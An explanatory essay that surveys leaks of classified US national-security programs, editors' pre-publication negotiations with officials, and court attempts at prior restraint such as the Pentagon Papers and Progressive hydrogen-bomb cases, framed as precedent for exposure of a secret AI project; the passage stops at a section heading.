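# Leaks of classified national-security programs and how governments responded

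## What counts as a leak, and which episodes can be compared?

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of classified information to the press or the public. Information is classified when a government formally marks it as secret and restricts it to people with a clearance and a need to know it. Over the past half-century, leaks have revealed a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) spying on American dissidents, warrantless wiretaps, secret prisons abroad and the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. People who study secret AI development use these episodes as precedents for what would happen if someone exposed a secret AI project, because they are the best available record of what a government does when outsiders learn of a program it meant to hide.

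That question has become less hypothetical. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes growing calls for the government to be more involved in securing frontier AI research, including a formal recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the Manhattan Project was the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that a June 2026 order already directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American eavesdropping service, decides which models cross the threshold.

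### How classification works

Presidents, rather than Congress, write most of the American rules on secrecy. The current rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, still named it as the governing order in August 2025, in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

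The order's three levels differ only in the harm an official expects from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. These include military plans, intelligence sources, and scientific and technological matters related to national security. Most secret AI work would presumably fall into the last of these.

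Few people make these original decisions. Far more copy, extract or summarise material that is already secret and carry its marking into new documents. In 2017, the last year with usable figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million of this second kind, according to *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 essay by Lauren Harper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A classification marking is therefore fairly weak evidence that a page is dangerous. The White House order forbids officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and those who do can face the same penalties as those who disclose secrets. It is unclear whether anyone checks that they comply. When the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of the guides that tell employees what to classify, it found eight deficient.

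Under the classification rules, publication does not by itself declassify leaked information. A document can appear on front pages and still be Top Secret, and an official who discusses it can still get into trouble.

To see classified information under the order, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. Compartmented programs restrict access further, each to its own list of approved people. The Defense Department and other agencies call these special access programs; intelligence agencies call them controlled access programs, which can contain compartments and sub-compartments. Officials may set up a program if they find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level will not protect it. They must keep the number of people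 with access "reasonably small". Some programs are unacknowledged, meaning that only people with access know they exist.

### Why few legislators and judges see these programs

Members of Congress and federal judges don't need security clearances because they hold constitutional offices, as ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) explains. The classified information a member of Congress can see depends largely on committee assignments, which party leaders control.

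The law requires reports on secret programs, but only to certain committees and leaders in Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, the Director of National Intelligence must brief them on every controlled access program at least twice a year. For the Pentagon's programs, the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires a yearly report to the defense committees that gives each program's budget request, costs so far, milestones and a "brief description". A member who sits on none of these committees can vote on the defense budget without being told about the secret programs it funds.

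Since 1980 a president has been able to limit advance notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress, the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the top member from each party on the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes this as an exception for extraordinary circumstances. The "Gang of Four", just the four committee members, hears about certain sensitive matters that are not covert actions, generally in oral briefings, according to the Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013). The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that when the Bush administration first told Congress about its warrantless surveillance, it told only those four.

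A legislator in that position has little help from staff. Staff usually do the reading, but the House and Senate limit how many of a member's personal staff may hold clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, adds that staff often lack the level of clearance they would need. In a memo for NPEC, a nonproliferation research group, former House subcommittee chief of staff Golan Rodgers argues that Congress has hampered its own oversight by restricting which members and staff may see secrets.

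Judges learn of a program only when a case or an application brings it before them, and people who do not know that a program exists cannot sue over it. Even on the special court that approves national-security wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), only the presiding judge knew about the warrantless program until January 2006, after newspapers had reported it. So most legislators and nearly all judges often learn of a program first from a leak, and they are reacting partly to having been left out.

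### Leaks, spying, authorised disclosures and official channels

A spy secretly passes classified information to a foreign state, whereas a leak to a newspaper reaches the public and alerts the government that its secret is out. The two are easily confused because prosecutors charge most people accused of leaking under the Espionage Act of 1917, which also covers spies. Writing about AI blurs the distinction too. *America's Superintelligence Project* focuses mainly on spying and sabotage, and claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party. When a laboratory tightens its security against that threat, it also makes it harder for an employee to warn the public, even though the employee's aim is quite different from a spy's.

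Disclosures authorised by a senior official, such as a minister or president, are not leaks, because the official has the authority to release the secret, but they may do as much damage. In July 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the president's remark about Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, and a former official's warning that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits, strain foreign relationships or get people killed. Outsiders find it hard to tell authorised disclosures from leaks, because a story that cites unnamed officials may rest on a leak, on a briefing that the White House approved, or on both.

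The last category is the official channel, a lawful route for reporting wrongdoing inside a secret program. Under a 1996 provision of the U.S. Code, secrecy agreements may not bar disclosures to Congress, or disclosures to an authorised official that are essential to reporting a violation of the law.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, as first passed, set out how employees and contractors of intelligence agencies could bring an "urgent concern" to Congress. They first took it to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general had 14 days to decide whether the complaint looked credible and, if it did, sent it to the head of the agency, who had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general did not pass it on, the employee could approach the committees directly, but first had to tell the agency head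 and follow instructions on how to do so securely. An urgent concern could be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about public policy.

Despite its name, the 1998 act did not itself forbid reprisals against whistleblowers. Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, issued in October 2012, partly filled that gap by barring agencies from dismissing intelligence employees, demoting them, removing their clearances or otherwise punishing them for a protected disclosure. It also lets employees appeal to a panel of inspectors general. Contractors did not get comparable protection in statute until 2018.

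Neither the act nor the directive covers a disclosure to the press. They also do little to help an employee who objects to a program that government lawyers or a secret court have approved. The official channel is for reporting broken rules, and a complaint that the rules themselves are wrong may not qualify.

### The main episodes

| Episode | First published | Source | What it revealed | Where it appeared |
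|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | June 1971 | Daniel Ellsberg, former Defense Department official | Top Secret history of US involvement in Vietnam, 1945–1967 | *The New York Times*, then *The Washington Post* |
| CIA domestic spying | December 1974 | Unnamed officials | CIA surveillance of antiwar activists and other Americans | *The New York Times* |
| CIA secret prisons | November 2005 | Unnamed officials and diplomats | Hidden prisons abroad for terrorism suspects | *The Washington Post* |
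| Warrantless wiretapping | December 2005 | Unnamed officials; Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later came forward | NSA monitoring of Americans' international calls and emails without court orders | *The New York Times* |
| Manning/WikiLeaks files | 2010 | Chelsea Manning, Army intelligence analyst | War reports from Afghanistan and Iraq, about 250,000 diplomatic cables, a video of a helicopter attack | WikiLeaks, with several newspapers |
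| Snowden disclosures | June 2013 | Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Bulk collection of phone records; collection of foreigners' communications from US companies | *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* |
| Discord leak | 2023 | Jack Teixeira, Air National Guardsman | Intelligence on the war in Ukraine and on allied governments | A private Discord chat group, then other sites and the press |

A Defense Department task force wrote the Pentagon Papers between 1967 and 1969. The study showed that every administration from Truman's to Johnson's had misled the public about the Vietnam War, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Pentagon Papers*. Very few people in government knew it existed. Ellsberg, who had worked on it, held back four volumes when he leaked the study, a restraint that the Federation of American Scientists' *A Bad Name* (2010) contrasts with later mass releases. The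 case is famous mainly because the government went to court to stop the newspapers. It is a rather weak precedent for leaks that expose a program, because the study was a history, mostly about earlier presidents.

The 1974 story is closer. The reporter Seymour Hersh described a large CIA operation inside the United States, where the agency's charter gave it no police powers, and reported that it had files on at least 10,000 Americans. Hersh drew on several sources rather than a single leaker, and William Colby, then the CIA's director, confirmed part of the account to him, so the story was not purely a leak.

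Both 2005 stories also came from reporters who pieced together accounts from many officials. Dana Priest's report on the prisons described sites that had operated at various times in eight countries, including several in Eastern Europe. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed that the NSA had been eavesdropping on people inside the United States under a presidential order, without the warrants that FISA normally required. Each story gave the public a description of a running program, with few supporting documents.

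Snowden supplied the documents. One program they described gathered records of whom Americans called, when and for how long, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Another, under Section 702, a 2008 addition to FISA, collected the communications of foreigners abroad and incidentally some Americans' emails and calls, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes in a review written ten years later.

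Manning and Teixeira, by contrast, disclosed large or miscellaneous collections of files that did not centre on any one program. Manning copied hers from a network that held material up to the Secret level. In August 2010 Representative Rush Holt, a critic of excessive secrecy, read some of the Afghan reports and concluded that their release "could indeed cause real harm to real people". Teixeira, who was 21 at his arrest, shared Top Secret material with online friends, and it spread from there. He seems to have had no public cause in mind, so his case is useful for studying how agencies respond to a breach but offers very little evidence of how they respond to an accusation.

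For an AI project, the episodes of 1974, 2005 and 2013 should count most, because they exposed programs that raised a legal question and were still running or had only recently stopped. But these episodes concern surveillance and detention, not a technology that might itself be dangerous.

### What the list leaves out

These seven cases are on the list because they are famous, and they became famous partly because of how governments, courts and legislatures responded. A list chosen this way will make it seem that governments respond to leaks a great deal.

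The Manhattan Project shows how much the public record of leaks can miss. It was among the most tightly guarded programs the United States has ever run, yet it produced more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Not all of those can have been serious, and an investigation doesn't mean that anything reached the press. The bomb stayed officially secret until its use in 1945, and historians could not read the security volume with that figure until the Energy Department released it in 2014. If most leaks are handled this way, the usual government response is a quiet inquiry that nobody outside hears about for decades. It is also unknown how many programs never leaked at all.

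The list is also entirely American, partly because American leaks are easier to study. The United States has held public hearings, published court opinions and tends to declassify its files eventually. It also has unusually strong protections for the press. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act of 1989 makes it a crime for intelligence staff to disclose anything about their work without authority, whether or not harm follows. One of the nearest parallels to an exposed AI project may be Israeli, since it involved a state-run technical program and an insider who thought it dangerous. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear centre, gave London's *Sunday Times* photographs and a description of Israel's secret weapons work. The exposure of a Chinese or British project could go very differently from anything in the table.

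## What happens between a newspaper and the government before a secret is published?

American reporters who learn of a secret program usually contact the government before publishing, though no law requires it. They ask for comment to find out whether the story is true and what harm it might do. Officials take the call because it is their best chance to stop or soften the story.

*Anatomy of a Secret* (Greenway, 2012) quotes a 2006 article by Bill Keller, then editor of *The New York Times*, and Dean Baquet, then editor of the *Los Angeles Times*, on how editors handle secrets before publication. Editors first give the responsible officials a fair chance to comment. If officials argue that publication would endanger national security, the editors put the story on hold and hear them out, often off the record so that they can speak freely. The editors then weigh the public's interest against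 the risk, though Keller and Baquet said they had no formula for doing so. They often publish the story but leave out some details. Joseph Lelyveld, one of Keller's predecessors, would consider a request to hold a story only if it came from the head of the agency, because he thought this would weed out trivial complaints.

Both sides learn things from these talks. In 2003 James Risen of the *Times* asked the CIA about a botched operation to pass flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran. Risen recalls in The Intercept's *The Biggest Secret* (2018) that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told him to forget the story and destroy his notes. In the same meeting, he writes, George Tenet, the CIA's director, confirmed the story and supplied details that Risen hadn't heard. The *Times* never ran the story.

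The government can also act on what it learns from a newspaper before anything is published. In late 2002 officials persuaded the *Times* to drop Risen's story about a secret CIA prison in Thailand. A Senate report later found that the newspaper's knowledge of the prison had contributed to the CIA's decision to close it.

### The hold on the wiretapping story

By the autumn of 2004 Risen and his colleague Eric Lichtblau had a draft about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. Risen called Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, and read him the opening paragraphs. Hayden gasped, said that whatever the agency was doing was legal and effective, and hung up. Within days he asked Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, not to run the story.

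Officials told the editors that the program was legal, that it was working, and that exposing it would ruin it and hundreds of thousands of Americans might die in a future attack, according to the filmmaker Michael Kirk, whose account PRI (2014) summarised. Keller turned the story down a week or two before the presidential election.

The reporters tried again after the vote, and officials mainly lobbied Taubman. Hayden invited him to NSA headquarters, where staff described foiled plots and internal safeguards. Taubman agreed not to pass on the technical details, even to his own reporters. Jane Harman, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and one of the few legislators who knew of the program, also called to ask him not to publish. In mid-December 2004 he rejected the story a second time.

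Risen then went on leave and wrote about the wiretapping in a book, *State of War*, due out in January 2006. He told his editors in the late summer or early autumn of 2005. They were furious, but after weeks of argument they let the reporting resume. Risen promised to cut the chapter if the paper again decided against publishing, though he writes that he never intended to keep that promise.

In December 2005, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story* reported a statement from Keller denying that the book had set the timing. He later told Greenway that the book had "put the issue back in play". Jill Abramson, then managing editor, remembers warning him that the editors would "look like idiots" if they were still holding the story when the book appeared.

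The book forced the editors to reconsider, and by then they also had reasons to distrust what officials had told them. Officials had claimed that, without a warrant, the NSA collected only records of calls and emails, not their contents. This was false, but Risen and Lichtblau needed some time to convince their editors. Taubman's promise of confidentiality probably made this harder, because he couldn't tell the two reporters, who were best placed to spot a false statement, what he had heard. An editor told about a secret AI model's capabilities would have the same trouble checking the claims.

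Lichtblau also found a source who said some officials feared prosecution over the program, which undercut the assurance that it was plainly legal. In late 2004, James Comey, the deputy attorney general, had urged the paper to hold the story but had not mentioned that he and other senior officials had nearly resigned over parts of the program that March. Keller also came to see the story as being about warrants rather than intelligence methods, as he explained in Frontline's *The New York Times' NSA wiretapping story*.

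On 5 December 2005 President Bush met Keller, Taubman and the paper's publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., in the Oval Office. As Keller paraphrases it, Bush warned that they would have blood on their hands if they published and another attack followed. Hayden described the plots the program had uncovered, including one to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge with blowtorches. Sulzberger found this "stunningly unconvincing". He asked to speak to three or four other people about whether the program was legal, and says nobody replied. Hayden doesn't recall the request.

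Even then the editors waited, because the White House had offered more meetings. Lichtblau then heard that the White House had considered asking a court for an injunction, as the Nixon administration had done over the Pentagon Papers. The *Times* published the story on its website on the evening of 15 December. The paper left out some details that officials thought would help terrorists.

The paper disclosed in the article that it had held the story "for a year", but the hold had lasted about thirteen months and had begun before the election. The paper's public editor, Byron Calame, sent 28 questions about the delay and got no answers. In August 2006 Keller finally told him that the main discussion had taken place "right on the eve of the election", according to Salon's *What the Times knew, and when it knew it* (2006). Keller said he had held the story because his sources had not been well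 placed enough to show that doubts about the program's legality were serious, and because candidates deserve time to respond to a damaging story.

Keller has been somewhat inconsistent about whether the election influenced the decision to hold the story. He told Frontline that it had not, and pointed out that the paper had run a damaging story about unguarded explosives in Iraq only days before the vote. But he told Greenway that sources had been pressing for publication before the election in order to hurt Bush, and that this "set off alarm bells". So the election did affect his judgement, at least of his sources. Nobody can say whether the story would have changed the result, and Keller thinks it might have helped Bush.

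### A submarine, secret prisons and bank records

The *Times* could hold the wiretapping story for so long partly because no competitor had it. By contrast, several news organisations knew in 1975 about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had disguised as a deep-sea mining vessel and used the year before to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The *Los Angeles Times* published an early, partly wrong account in February. William Colby, the CIA's director, then asked editors around the country to hold off because the agency hoped to go back for the rest of the submarine. Most agreed, including those at *The New York Times*, where Seymour Hersh had been pursuing the story.

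The hold lasted until 18 March, when the columnist Jack Anderson, who considered the project a waste of money, broadcast the story on the radio. Other outlets quickly followed. Soviet ships watched the site, and the CIA gave up its second attempt. Colby's warning had been accurate. The CIA lost an opportunity to gather intelligence, though no deaths are known to have resulted.

Before *The Washington Post* reported on the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005, the paper and government officials disagreed over whether to name the Eastern European host countries. Dana Priest of the *Post* told WNYC Studios that officials had not demanded that the paper drop the story. According to the *Post*'s explanation, which Just World News reproduced, officials had argued that naming the countries might disrupt counterterrorism work and expose the countries to terrorist retaliation. After discussions with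 Priest and fellow editors, Leonard Downie, the executive editor, decided to withhold the names but identify the region.

FAIR, a group that monitors the press, called the omitted locations the story's most crucial information. Its objection has some force, because the prisons would have been illegal in the United States and people in a host country could hardly hold their government to account without knowing it was involved. NPR's *Secret CIA Prisons Raise Human Rights Concerns* (2005) reported many denials from across Eastern Europe. Within days Human Rights Watch pointed to Poland and Romania, so the countries' names stayed secret only briefly.

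In June 2006 the *Times* reported that the government was searching records from SWIFT, a Belgian-based network that carries messages between banks, to trace terrorists' money. Treasury Secretary John Snow had asked Keller not to publish the story. Risen calls the administration's effort halfhearted, but Snow publicly rejected that description at the time. Risen remembers the public reaction as even fiercer than the one to the wiretapping story.

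Calame supported the decision at first, but some months later he wrote in a column, quoted by Lawfare, that the reasons to publish had been "slightly outweighed". He had found no evidence that the program broke American law or that anyone had misused the data. That makes SWIFT a weaker case for publication than the wiretapping or the prisons.

### What changed when the files spread

In all these cases officials knew which editors they had to persuade. WikiLeaks made persuasion much harder in 2010 by giving the same Afghan war reports to *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *Der Spiegel*, in three countries, and publishing most of them itself. Before the diplomatic cables came out later that year, the *Times* reviewed its selection with the State Department, removed some material and passed the department's concerns to the other outlets. But the *Times* could make promises only about what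 it published itself, and in September 2011 WikiLeaks released the entire collection of cables with the names left in.

Snowden chose his reporters partly because the *Times* had held its wiretapping story. He did not trust the paper and took his documents to its competitors, WGBH (2014) reported. Baquet, who by then edited the *Times*, called losing the story "really painful". Editors still called officials before publishing Snowden's documents, but *The Guardian* gave them hours rather than months to respond to its first story. In July 2013, under pressure from the British government, *The Guardian* destroyed computers holding its copy of the files. The reporting continued because other copies were in the United States and Brazil.

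By 2014, one newspaper could do little to protect a secret by withholding it, because other outlets might publish it. That year the *Post* reported that the NSA could record every phone call in a foreign country, but withheld the country's name at officials' request. Two months later *The Intercept* reported that the NSA was doing this in the Bahamas and in a second country, which it declined to name for fear of violence. Within days, WikiLeaks identified the second country as Afghanistan.

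### Britain's standing notices

In Britain, a permanent committee of officials and media representatives issues Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) notices, the successors of the "D-notices" that date from before the First World War. The standing notices list the kinds of information that could do harm, such as details of military operations, weapons, intelligence methods and people in sensitive jobs. Editors and journalists who are unsure about a story can ask the committee's secretary for advice on what to leave out.

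The system is voluntary, and following the advice does not protect editors from prosecution under the Official Secrets Act. It does let a journalist discuss a particular detail without first bargaining with the agency the story is about. But the committee has little influence over foreign publishers. *The Guardian* did not consult it before publishing the first Snowden stories, but did seek its advice on later ones.

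### Do the talks prevent harm or protect abuses?

Talks between a newspaper and the government are easiest to defend when the danger is specific and brief. Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) reported that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* learned of the January 2026 American raid on Venezuela shortly before it began, and held the news for several hours after officials warned that publishing could expose the troops. The account relies on two unnamed sources, and neither paper confirmed it at the time.

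FAIR (2026) criticised even this hold, asking why the papers had not reported what they knew. Some members of Congress objected that Congress had not authorised the attack. A hold of a few hours can protect soldiers, but it can also keep legislators from objecting until the operation is over.

Risen had agreed to a similar request about a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Tenet asked him not to reveal that CIA officers were in Afghanistan seeking help against Osama bin Laden. Tenet said the story would endanger the officers. Risen later wondered whether publishing it might have started a debate that made the CIA take the effort more seriously.

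In the wiretapping case, officials were in effect arguing for permanent secrecy, because if exposure would help terrorists in 2004, it would presumably still do so in 2010. There is still little evidence of harm. Hayden told Greenway that nobody can measure the calls the NSA failed to intercept, and in 2013 he conceded that he could not prove any harm from the stories, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that was suing over the surveillance. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued to Frontline that terrorists knew the United States was listening but not how well, and would have tightened their security. That is plausible, but it is an inference from how such groups usually behave. Omitting technical details may have prevented some damage, though the editors could have decided what to omit in a few days.

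The drawbacks of the hold are easier to see. Voters chose a president without knowing about the program. Congress spent much of 2005 debating the Patriot Act's limits on surveillance while most members did not know that the president had bypassed the existing limits. Lichtblau, whose editors had assigned him to cover that debate, once asked Harman in a Capitol corridor about the contradiction. She whispered that he should not discuss it there because her own aides did not know about the program.

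Whether the hold prolonged the wiretapping is less certain. Bush defended the program when the story appeared, and it continued until January 2007, when the government brought it under the FISA court's authority. If the story had run in 2004, that change might have come a year earlier, or the administration might have resisted longer because Bush was more popular then.

The people involved still disagree about whether the wait improved the story. Taubman thought in 2004 that the reporting had gaps, but after Snowden's disclosures he said he would have decided differently if he had known how much more there was to find. Lichtblau believes all the important elements were there in 2004. Keller is comfortable with both of his decisions. In the autumn of 2005, while the editors were still undecided, Risen secretly met an editor at another national news organisation and offered to bring a story,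 which he did not identify, if it hired him. The editor replied that his publication would never run a story over the White House's national-security objections.

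## Can a court stop publication?

When officials can't talk an editor out of a story, they can ask a judge for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. Few editors would defy such an order, because they would almost certainly be punished for contempt of court, whereas someone charged with a crime after publishing may persuade a jury to acquit. American judges have very rarely granted these orders against the press over national security, and never for long. In the two main cases, over the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the material came out anyway.

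### Seventeen days in June 1971

*The New York Times* published its first article on the Pentagon Papers on Sunday 13 June. According to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019), President Nixon's first thought was that the study would embarrass his Democratic predecessors. On Monday he told an aide that he would rather prosecute the leaker than the newspaper. But John Mitchell, the attorney general, warned him that they would "look a little foolish" if they did nothing. Nixon agreed to act, adding that the people at the *Times* were "our enemies" anyway.

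The Justice Department sued, and on 15 June Judge Murray Gurfein, whom Nixon had appointed a month earlier, ordered the *Times* to halt its series until 19 June. He reasoned that a short delay would do less harm than an irreversible disclosure. The paper had printed three articles before the order.

*The Washington Post* obtained its own copy and began publishing on Friday 18 June. That afternoon William Rehnquist, a Justice Department official who later became chief justice, telephoned the *Post*'s editor, Ben Bradlee. Rehnquist read him a statement that the Espionage Act prohibited publication and asked for the documents back, as First Amendment Watch's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers* recounts. The *Post* kept publishing, and the government sued it in Washington. Judge Gerhard Gesell refused to halt publication even temporarily, partly because other people had copies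 and would go on leaking them. An appeals panel overruled him 2–1.

On Saturday 19 June, after a closed hearing, Gurfein refused to grant a longer injunction. Government witnesses had given him no convincing reason, apart from embarrassment, why publishing a history would endanger the country. The *Times* was still barred from publishing while the government appealed. On Monday Gesell held his own hearing and again ruled for the *Post*, before the appeals court's five o'clock deadline.

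The two appeals courts ruled on Wednesday 23 June and disagreed. The Washington court upheld Gesell by seven votes to two. The New York court voted five to three to send the *Times* case back to Gurfein to examine a new list of passages the government considered dangerous. The Supreme Court took both cases on Friday, heard argument on Saturday 26 June and ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three on Wednesday 30 June. By then the *Times* had been barred from publishing the documents for fifteen days.

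While *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were under court orders not to publish the Pentagon Papers, Daniel Ellsberg, who had gone into hiding, was distributing copies to other newspapers. The government obtained orders against *The Boston Globe* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, but several other papers printed extracts without being sued. The night before the Supreme Court ruled, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the study into the record of a Senate subcommittee.

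### What the justices agreed on, and what they left open

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that any prior restraint on publication faces a "heavy presumption" that it is unconstitutional, and that the government had not met its burden of justifying one. The Court's unsigned opinion was three paragraphs long and did not describe what would have been enough. Each of the nine justices also wrote separately, so the reasons have to be pieced together from their opinions.

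Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment barred all court orders to stop publication. William Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He accepted that modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

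Potter Stewart's opinion supplied the test that federal courts have used in later cases. He believed officials were right that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted against them because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Under this test, the government has to show that the damage is practically certain, that it will follow soon and directly from publication, and that nobody could repair it afterwards.

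Byron White joined Stewart, and also noted that Congress had never authorised injunctions of this kind. Thurgood Marshall made that his main point. Congress had considered outlawing such disclosures in 1917 and 1957 and refused both times, so he thought judges should not prohibit them on their own. If Congress had passed a narrow law allowing injunctions, White and Marshall might have voted differently. Their votes and those of the three dissenters would have given the government a majority.

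The Free Speech Center's *New York Times Co. v. United States (1971)* treats the case as an ambiguous victory because the Court did not say when censorship might be lawful. Many journalists drew a simpler lesson. Marcus Brauchli, a former executive editor of *The Washington Post*, says in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Did the Pentagon Papers matter* that the Pentagon Papers established an understanding that reporters could publish whatever they got hold of and nobody could stop them.

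In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White wrote that the government's failure to get an injunction did not protect a newspaper from criminal charges, and that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts too weak for an injunction. He pointed to a section of the criminal code that expressly forbids publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Stewart joined this opinion, and two of the dissenters broadly agreed with what White said about prosecution. Douglas argued that the main section of the Espionage Act did not cover publishing, because it punishes anyone who "communicates" defense information, whereas other sections also mention publishing. The justices didn't settle the point, and the government prosecuted Ellsberg but never charged the newspapers.

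The dissenters complained mainly that the cases had been rushed. John Harlan noted that the written record in the *Times* case reached the Court at seven or eight the evening before the argument, and the briefs less than two hours before it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that no judge in either case knew all the facts. He found it unreasonable that the *Times*, after studying the documents for three or four months, expected the courts to deal with them in days. But a slower schedule would have prolonged the temporary orders against publication before anyone had proved they were justified. Brennan thought even those orders had been unconstitutional.

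Harlan's other argument would have changed the outcome. He thought a judge could decide only whether the subject fell within the president's power over foreign relations, and whether the head of the responsible department had personally determined that disclosure would do irreparable harm. The judge could not reconsider how great the harm would be. Under this rule, the secretary of state or defense could have stopped nearly any story about foreign policy by signing a statement that it would do irreparable harm.

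### Did the government's predictions come true?

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who represented the government before the Supreme Court, had given the justices a sealed brief listing eleven items whose publication, he said, would do immediate and irreparable harm. The first was four volumes on secret peace negotiations. He argued that if newspapers printed rude remarks about the intermediaries, channels that might end the war could close. Allies with troops in Vietnam might also take offence, he said, which would slow the American withdrawal. On prisoners of war, he wrote that "the longer prisoners are held, the more will die." He also listed the names and activities of CIA agents, military contingency plans, an estimate of how the Soviet Union would react to the war, and references to communications intelligence.

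John Prados, an analyst at a private research group that presses for declassification, later checked these claims against the documents in the National Security Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*. No newspaper had the four negotiating volumes, because Ellsberg had held them back. The government released nearly all of their text in 1978, and its more than a thousand pages contained eight references to Australia, South Korea and Thailand, none of them derogatory. Nearly all the CIA officers named in the study were well-known senior figures, such as the agency's directors, and the one clandestine officer had already left.

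Prados had the advantage of hindsight, and some of his judgements about what Moscow or Hanoi already knew are guesses. His best evidence comes from the government's own 1972 edition of the study, which included in full the military plans that Griswold had called too dangerous to print. Government censors also removed a footnote about Soviet weapons from one volume but left the identical footnote in another.

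Griswold later came to a similar view. In a 1989 *Post* article quoted by First Amendment Watch, he wrote, "I have never seen any trace of a threat to the national security". He concluded that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment, and that publishing facts about past events is very rarely dangerous, "apart from details of weapons systems".

White and Stewart ruled for the newspapers, though both expected publication to do some real damage. Some damage may have gone unseen, for example if a foreign diplomat decided against a conversation, but nobody seems to have found any. The most likely explanation is that judges with a few days and a sealed list are poor at telling serious secrets from embarrassing ones.

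### The hydrogen-bomb article

Eight years later the government had a much better case. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and anti-nuclear activist, wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He had no security clearance or leaked documents, and worked from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb kept citizens from debating it. In early 1979 the magazine sent a draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that much of the draft was secret and offered to rewrite it without the sensitive parts, but the editors refused.

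Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone thinks of it until the government declassifies it, which is why people call it "born secret". The Act makes it a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign country. Unlike the Espionage Act, it also allows the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction. This is the kind of authority from Congress that White and Marshall had found missing in 1971.

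The dispute was about the Teller–Ulam design, in which radiation from an atomic explosion compresses and ignites separate fusion fuel. The government, supported by the physicist Hans Bethe, argued that Morland had put together ideas that no public source had combined. The magazine's experts replied that a competent physicist could have worked out the same design from encyclopedias. Some of the government's evidence was secret, and Morland and his editors could not read it because they had declined security clearances.

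Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March 1979 and a preliminary injunction later that month. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb took a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage a precious freedom, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war. He also said he saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

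Then the secret started to come out elsewhere. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open library shelves at Los Alamos, the government laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Warren refused to lift the injunction. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote a senator a long letter with his own account of the design and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order barring one of them, a student paper in Berkeley, California, from printing it. The next day, 16 September, the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter. The government dropped its case a day later, and no appeals court ever decided whether Warren had been right to issue the injunction. Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

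### Why a weapon design was different from a history

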